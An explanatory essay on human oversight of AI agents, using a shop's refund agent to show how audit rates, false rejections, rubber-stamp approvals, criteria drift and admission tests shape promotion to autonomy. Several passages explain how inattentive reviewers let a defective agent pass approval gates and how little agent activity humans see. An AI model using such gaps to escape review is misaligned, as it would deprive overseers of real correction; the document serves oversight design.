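*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system that runs scientific computing jobs, still requires approval for every job submission. Its developers say that removing approval for a type of action would require evidence that the agent can do it reliably without human correction. Only audits after approval is removed can show this directly, because the agent is then working without a reviewer.

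They are also needed for demotion. At the Digital Apprentice's top tier, people step in only for exceptions, so the correction rate can stay near zero while the agent gets worse. The system's check for unfamiliar cases may catch some problems, but not new errors on familiar types of claims.

Suppose the shop audits a random tenth of the promoted refunds after payment, and the auditors catch 60% of the defects in that sample. They then find 6% of all defects, so on average about 17 wrong refunds go out by the time they find the first one. This average doesn't depend on the defect rate, although a worse agent reaches it sooner. Doubling the audit share would reduce it to about eight. Keeping the share at a tenth but using careful blind audits that catch every defect would reduce it to ten.

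One defect isn't enough reason to demote an agent if the shop accepts a 1% defect rate. Suppose the shop demotes an agent when accurate auditors find at least three defects in a block of 60 audits. An agent with a 1% defect rate would be demoted in about 2% of blocks, and one whose rate had risen to 5% in about 58%. If the agent handles 60 claims a week, auditing a tenth of them completes a block in ten weeks. Auditing half completes one in two weeks, which is better just after a promotion or a model update.

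The shop can then reduce the share in steps as clean audits accumulate. At six audits a week, a year of clean results from the same version would rule out a 1% defect rate, provided the auditors miss nothing. The shop should keep seeding errors, because auditors may also check less closely as defects become rare.

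## How can poor review at the start stall the move to more autonomy?

Poor review in the first weeks can keep a good agent under full supervision for months, and staff may well blame the agent. The decision to give an agent more autonomy depends on a record of reviewed cases, and staff start building that record when they know least about the agent. During this cold start, they have few labelled cases, the rubric is still a draft, and reviewers are learning the job.

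### A flawless agent that keeps failing

Reviewers who falsely reject 3% of sound proposals will reject 3% of a flawless agent's work. If the promotion gate requires a lower rejection rate, the agent can pass only by luck, which becomes less likely as more proposals are reviewed. With a limit of 2%, a flawless agent passes about 42% of the time on a sample of 100 proposals, but only about 3% on a sample of 1,000.

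A practitioner's blog, tianpan.co (2026), gives an example gate with a limit exactly at this floor. It requires, among other conditions, that people override the agent less than 3% of the time over 500 operations or 30 days, whichever takes longer. The example below applies that condition alone to 500 refunds.

| Agent's defect rate | Reviewers' catch rate | False-rejection rate | Expected overrides | Chance of passing |
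|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 3% | 15 | 46% |
| 1% | 60% | 3% | 18 | 21% |
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 29 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 12 | 75% |

An agent that gets one refund in 20 wrong is more likely to pass with inattentive reviewers than a flawless agent is with strict ones.

A rule that counts consecutive approvals has the same problem. Ruling out a 5% defect rate takes 59 clean approvals in a row, and each false rejection resets the count. Let *f* be the false-rejection rate and *E*ₖ the average number of reviews a flawless agent needs to get *k* approvals in a row. The agent first needs *k* − 1 in a row, which takes *E*ₖ₋₁ reviews on average, and then one more approval. With probability *f*, that last review is a false rejection and the agent has to start again. So

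*E*ₖ = *E*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + *f* × *E*ₖ

Starting from *E*₀ = 0, this gives

*E*ₖ = [1 / (1 − *f*)^*k* − 1] / *f*

*Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k* (Mane, 2023) derives the same average as part of a more general result. For 59 approvals and the shop's 60 small damage claims a week, the average works out as follows.

| False-rejection rate | Average reviews needed | Weeks at 60 a week |
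|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | 1 |
| 1% | 81 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 168 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 392 | 6.5 |
| 10% | About 5,000 | 83 |

A false-rejection rate of 10% is plausible if the gate counts every edit as a rejection, because wording changes alone could produce it. Monthly retraining makes the problem worse because it restarts the count. If each version gets about 260 reviews before the restart, a flawless version has an 83% chance of reaching 59 approvals in a row at a 3% false-rejection rate, but only 4% at a 10% rate.

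Nobody can tell from the log whether the agent's defects or the reviewers' mistakes caused the rejections. A flawless agent whose reviewers falsely reject 5% of its outputs needs 392 reviews on average, and so does an agent with a 5% defect rate and perfect reviewers.

AWS's tier scheme similarly requires an agent's score to stay above the promotion threshold for an entire rolling window. If a strict stand-in reviewer pushes the score below the threshold for a few days, the agent can't be promoted until those days drop out of the window.

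The easiest remedy is to have a senior reviewer check every rejection, as described earlier, which removes the floor if the senior reviewer is always right. The shop could instead raise the gate's limit to allow for false rejections, but in the first month it won't have enough cases to estimate their rate well.

### A record without rejections

Reviewers who approve everything leave the shop with no examples of bad proposals. The shop handles 1,200 refunds in its first four weeks, and 60 are defective at the usual 5% rate. The table divides them among the confidence bands from the calibration example and shows how many defects reviewers would log at three catch rates. The middle rate, 13.6%, is how often Anthropic's paid testers blocked a planted dangerous command.

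| Confidence score | Proposals | Defective | Recorded at 60% | Recorded at 13.6% | Recorded at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 600 | 6 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 97% to 99% | 300 | 12 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 93% to 97% | 180 | 18 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Below 93% | 120 | 24 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 0 |

With about eight recorded defects, the shop can barely tell whether high-scoring proposals are safer. If it has recorded none, every score band looks 100% right and a curve fitted to the verdicts pushes every probability towards 100%, so the shop has no basis for choosing a threshold.

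Software may still produce a threshold from such a record. Under the conformal rule described earlier, with a 2% limit, 50 labelled proposals without a recorded defect are enough to let the whole queue skip review. This misleads a careless organisation into allowing more autonomy, while a careful one stalls because it cannot trust the record.

An outside assessor should notice when human approval isn't genuine. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists the evidence that would support a claim that it is. The list includes how long approvals took, how often reviewers edited or rejected proposals, whether they could see the consequences of an action, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also includes tests with harmless but materially wrong proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect. A log of 1,200 quick approvals and no rejections provides little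 of this evidence.

*Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) applies a similar standard in its proposed system, which would stop admitting new automated procedures for a task if reviewers approved within seconds, never opened the evidence and rejected nothing for a quarter.

### Early records that nobody can repair

The shop may be able to correct the first month's labels later if the log contains exact copies of the inputs and proposals. A careful reviewer would judge all 1,200 cases again, which would take 60 hours at three minutes each.

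If the log contains only verdicts and links, like the thin record of the kettle return, the cases are probably useless as labels. Missing reason codes are less serious. At the running example's error rates, the month contains about 70 rejections, which a senior reviewer could go through in three and a half hours, although the reasons for some would remain unclear.

For agents' memory, Jarmak advises keeping every permitted raw record from the first run and treating summaries as something to rebuild from those records. A team can't tune its summaries on the first day because it hasn't seen any failures yet, but it can make sure that early mistakes remain recoverable. The advice applies here too, because the shop doesn't yet know which distinctions will matter in its rubric.

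### Reviewers' standards change as they work

A complete record can still contain labels that follow different rules. Suppose the draft rubric allows refunds for damaged goods and doesn't mention photographs. For two weeks, reviewers approve claims that have no photograph. Then, after several doubtful claims, they start to require one. If 30 claims a week arrive without a photograph, the first four weeks contain 60 approvals and 60 rejections for the same kind of request. A model trained on all of them would follow neither rule and would estimate that such claims have a 50% chance of approval.

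*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) named this effect criteria drift. The study found that developers kept changing their criteria while grading a language model's outputs, and grading helped them work out what they wanted. The paper compares this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover common errors. When a model or its instructions change, the outputs change too, so people may need to reconsider the criteria and grade again.

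Later research suggests this is normal. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool built on the assumption that people discover their criteria by looking at examples. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that domain experts and ordinary users added and refined criteria after seeing outputs. But some earlier themes became less common, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention. The paper raises the question of whether people were improving their criteria or just fitting them to the outputs they had seen.

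Both probably happen in a refund queue. The photograph rule fills a real gap, but if the shop adds a rule for every odd mistake the agent makes in March, the rubric may describe that version of the agent very well but help little with the next one. The shop can test this by giving the amended rubric to someone who hasn't seen the cases that prompted the changes and checking whether that person reaches the right verdicts on new ones.

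The shop can measure drift by asking reviewers to judge some of the same cases again. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated research ideas in two waves, with a control idea in both. In one analysis, the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the control idea from that person's second-wave ratings of AI-generated ideas. This separates a change in the ideas from a change in the person judging them.

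For refunds, the same adjustment can correct an average but not an individual label. Suppose five reviewers judge 20 control cases in week 1 and again in week 4, and their rejections rise from 5 to 9 out of 100. Stricter reviewing might then account for four percentage points of any rise in the agent's rejection rate, but with so few verdicts, that difference could easily be chance. The repeated cases are more useful for finding which rule reviewers have started to read differently.

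The Digital Apprentice framework by Weber and Taneja gives three possible causes of a falling quality score: the agent has gotten worse, the expert's methods have changed, or the criteria have shifted. Its remedy for shifted criteria is to revise the rubric and adjust the older scores to match. That only works if the organization still has the original cases.

### An admission test that rejected every batch

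Weber and Taneja published an experiment in September 2026 that shows how a test meant to keep out bad updates can prevent a new system from learning at all. The software had to decide, for each question, whether to search a knowledge base or answer directly. One version decided by majority vote among past corrections stored in its memory. The memory started empty, so this version answered every question directly.

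Corrections arrived in batches, and a batch could enter the memory only if an admission test found evidence that it wouldn't make the software worse by more than a set margin. The first few corrections made the software score slightly worse than the simple policy of always answering directly, and the test rejected them. It rejected every later batch too, so the memory was still empty at the end. Accuracy stayed flat throughout, as it would have if the method didn't work.

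Saving up the rejected corrections didn't help. The software had only ever answered directly, so its only possible mistake was failing to search, and all 69 corrections were to search instead. A majority vote among them would have sent every question to the knowledge base. When Weber and Taneja started from a version that searched too often, they got 55 corrections, 50 of which were to answer directly.

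Storing the apparent successes as well restored a mix of both answers and raised accuracy by 0.131 from the starting point. Identical runs of the experiment could differ by 0.118, almost as much as that gain, so its exact size is uncertain. On kinds of questions the software hadn't learned from, accuracy rose by only 0.023.

A program, not human reviewers, inferred these corrections from the software's logs and another model's grades, and 70% to 83% of the mistakes it flagged were real. The experiment therefore shows that an admission test can cause a deadlock, but not that human review has caused one.

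Human corrections can be just as one-sided. If the refund agent starts out too generous, nearly every substantive edit will reduce a refund. An agent trained only on those edits would see almost no cases where a full refund was right. Confirmed approvals supply those cases, which is another reason to make sure reviewers check outputs before approving them.

The shop could also get stuck if its test for releasing a retrained agent requires more evidence than the shop has. Suppose it must show, with 95% confidence, that the new version's defect rate is at most five percentage points higher than the old one's, and it tests each version on a separate set of 100 cases. If each version produces five defective outputs, the one-sided margin of error is about 5.1 points, so the new version fails despite matching the old one. With 400 cases per version, if both have a true defect rate of 5%, the new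 version would pass about 94% of the time. Running both versions on the same cases would usually require fewer cases.

### How a stall sustains itself

A stall also affects the reviewers. The shop probably planned to spend less time on review as the agent proved reliable. If the agent isn't promoted and the business grows, the same staff have to check more proposals.

If reviewers have ten hours a week in total, they can spend two minutes on each of 300 refunds and catch 60% of defects. The table shows estimates for larger queues, based on Lijo's formula from earlier, in which the chance of finding a defect rises with the time spent. The estimates assume that the defect rate stays at 5% and that reviewers never reject a sound proposal.

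| Refunds a week | Minutes each | Catch rate | Wrong refunds paid each week | Clean approvals needed to rule out a 5% defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 60% | 6 | About 100 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 50% | 10 | About 120 |
| 600 | 1 | 37% | 19 | About 160 |

As the reviews get worse, the shop needs more of them to justify ending review. If staff kept spending two minutes on each review at 400 refunds a week, the backlog would grow by 100 customers a week, and staff would feel more and more pressure to hurry.

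These figures come from a formula, not from watching people, but other authors describe the same tendency. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can fall when approval requests become too frequent or time-pressured. Jarmak cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 code changes a week for human review, and notes that this figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone reads them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that long use of AI systems also weakens the skills that oversight requires. If they are right, a year of approving the agent's refunds could leave staff less able to judge a refund themselves.

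*READY or Not* shows how less reliable human review can increase the amount of review needed. The researchers looked for the cheapest review policy for 16 AI systems on a clinical audit task, at 31 reliability targets each. When they lowered the assumed success rate of human reviewers from 90% to 80% and kept the systems' answers the same, the average share of cases sent to a person rose from 53% to 76%. Reviewers' mistakes used up more of the permitted errors, leaving fewer for the AI systems. In 311 of the 496 combinations, the policy sent every case to a person.

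The shop can break the loop by limiting how much it asks of reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and level of risk, and tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each case and the share of seeded errors caught. The shop's limit would be 300 refunds a week until it hires more staff or has good enough evidence to stop reviewing some refunds.

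There seems to be no published account of a deployment that stalled because of poor early review. Companies have little reason to publicise one, and a team in that position might not recognise the cause. The closest evidence is a survey of businesses that use AI agents, reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). In August 2026, 56% allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop suggests that businesses became more cautious, but the survey doesn't connect their caution to bad review records. A drop that large in one month may also partly reflect a change in who answered.

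### Promotion on worthless approvals

A reviewer who approves every refund after five seconds will produce 59 consecutive approvals in about five minutes, and the agent will pass the clean-run test whatever its defect rate. If reviewers instead spend two minutes on each proposal and falsely reject 10% of the sound ones, even a flawless agent needs about 167 hours of review to pass the same test.

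Some advice makes this failure more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn from the user's behaviour when to ask for permission, so that someone who always approves web searches would no longer be asked about them. This is sensible for web searches, which do little harm. But the same rule applied to refunds would remove review from exactly the tasks on which reviewers had stopped paying attention.

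The companies that build the most advanced models also show little sign of a stall. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes from their public reports that they are rapidly reducing human review of AI agents' research work. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. The paper estimates that people see roughly 0.0001% of agent activity or less. This suggests that companies under pressure to move quickly may be more likely to reduce review too early than too late. It doesn't show that Anthropic relied on worthless approvals, since people can supervise through monitors as well as by approving each action.

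### The refund agent's first month

The shop can guard against both failures without delaying the launch. Staff review every live proposal from the first day, so customers have the same protection as before, but the labels from the first two weeks don't count towards calibration or promotion.

Before launch, the shop runs the agent on closed refund requests and picks two sets of 40. Each has 20 clearly sound proposals, 10 borderline ones and 10 defective ones, with seeded errors filling any shortfall. A random selection would contain too few mistakes. In Jarmak's example, 2% of the items in a workload are defective, so a random 100 would include about two, and missing one would change the measured catch rate by 50 points.

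The table assumes five reviewers plus the person responsible for the refund rules. It also assumes that a careful judgement takes three minutes, an ordinary review takes two and preparing a seeded error takes ten.

| When | Extra work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The rules owner settles the right answers for all 80 shared cases | 4 |
| Week 1 | Five reviewers judge the first 40 shared cases blind | 10 |
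| End of week 1 | One-hour reviewer alignment session for all six people | 6 |
| Week 2 | Five reviewers judge the second 40 shared cases blind | 10 |
| End of week 2 | Second alignment session, then the rubric is final for now | 6 |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | A second person reviews 30 live proposals a week blind | 3 |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | A senior reviewer checks all rejections, about 18 a week | 2 |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | Staff prepare and review 12 seeded errors | 2 |
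| Week 4 | Five reviewers repeat 20 of the first shared cases | 5 |
| Total | | 48 |

At each alignment session, staff start with the cases they disagreed on and explain which rule they applied. The rules owner then amends the rubric. The log keeps everyone's original verdicts.

The second set tests whether the rubric is ready. Five reviewers give 100 verdicts on its 20 sound proposals. If more than five of those verdicts are wrongful rejections, the shop holds another session and tries a new set before it freezes the rubric. If the verdicts were independent, this rule would delay a team with a 3% false-rejection rate about 8% of the time and one with a 10% rate about 94% of the time. The rule catches the kind of problem that would stall promotion for a year, without requiring more precision than the shop yet has the resources to achieve.

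Review decisions count as labels from the Monday of week 3. From then on, reviewers mark doubtful cases "cannot tell" instead of inventing a rule. If the shop has to change a rule, it gives the rubric a new version number and lists the claim types affected, and only the labels for those types lose their value. The 600 decisions from the first two weeks stay in the log, marked as earlier than that date. They are a good source of realistic seeded errors, and staff can judge some of them again under the final rubric.

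If small damage claims are the first candidates for promotion, the shop can draw all 30 weekly blind reviews at random from that type. By the end of week 4 it will have 60 reviews, enough for the 59-case test. The 153-case test allows three defects and is fairer to a good agent, but it takes just over five weeks of blind reviews, so the shop should choose between the two tests before it sees any results. The shop needs four months of seeded errors to measure a useful catch rate, so the 12 it has are only a start.

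### Starting fast and cleaning up later

Ordinary review of 1,200 refunds takes 40 hours, so this procedure more than doubles the reviewers' work in the first month. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how poorly they would review without it.

Handing over small damage claims saves about two hours of review a week, before subtracting time spent on audits. The 48 hours needed for the full procedure are worth spending only if they avoid a delay of at least 24 weeks or so. Under the clean-run rule, a 3% false rejection rate delays a flawless agent by less than two weeks on average, so the procedure would take more time than it saves for this task alone. At 10%, the delay is about 82 weeks, and the procedure saves much more time than it takes. If the same labels eventually let the agent take over the whole queue, which takes ten hours of review a week, avoiding a delay of five weeks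 is enough to justify the procedure.

Starting fast is more reasonable than the risks above might suggest. If the shop has stored its inputs, it could later check the month's 70 rejections and 200 randomly chosen approvals in about 13.5 hours. That takes less than a third of the time the full procedure does, and may be enough for a rough estimate of the agent's defect rate. But the later check won't undo any training already done on bad labels, and reviewers who disagree about the rules will keep giving inconsistent verdicts until someone settles the disagreement with them.

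The shop can put off choosing between the two approaches. From the first day, it should store complete records, have a senior reviewer check the rejections, and set a date from which labels count. These steps take little effort. It can then run the first set of shared cases and the first alignment session, which take 18 hours including the rules owner's time. If reviewers wrongly reject no more than five in 100 and catch most of the defects, the shop can freeze the rubric a week early and skip the second round, which would take another 18 hours. If they do much worse, the shop can fix the problem before it builds a record on their decisions.
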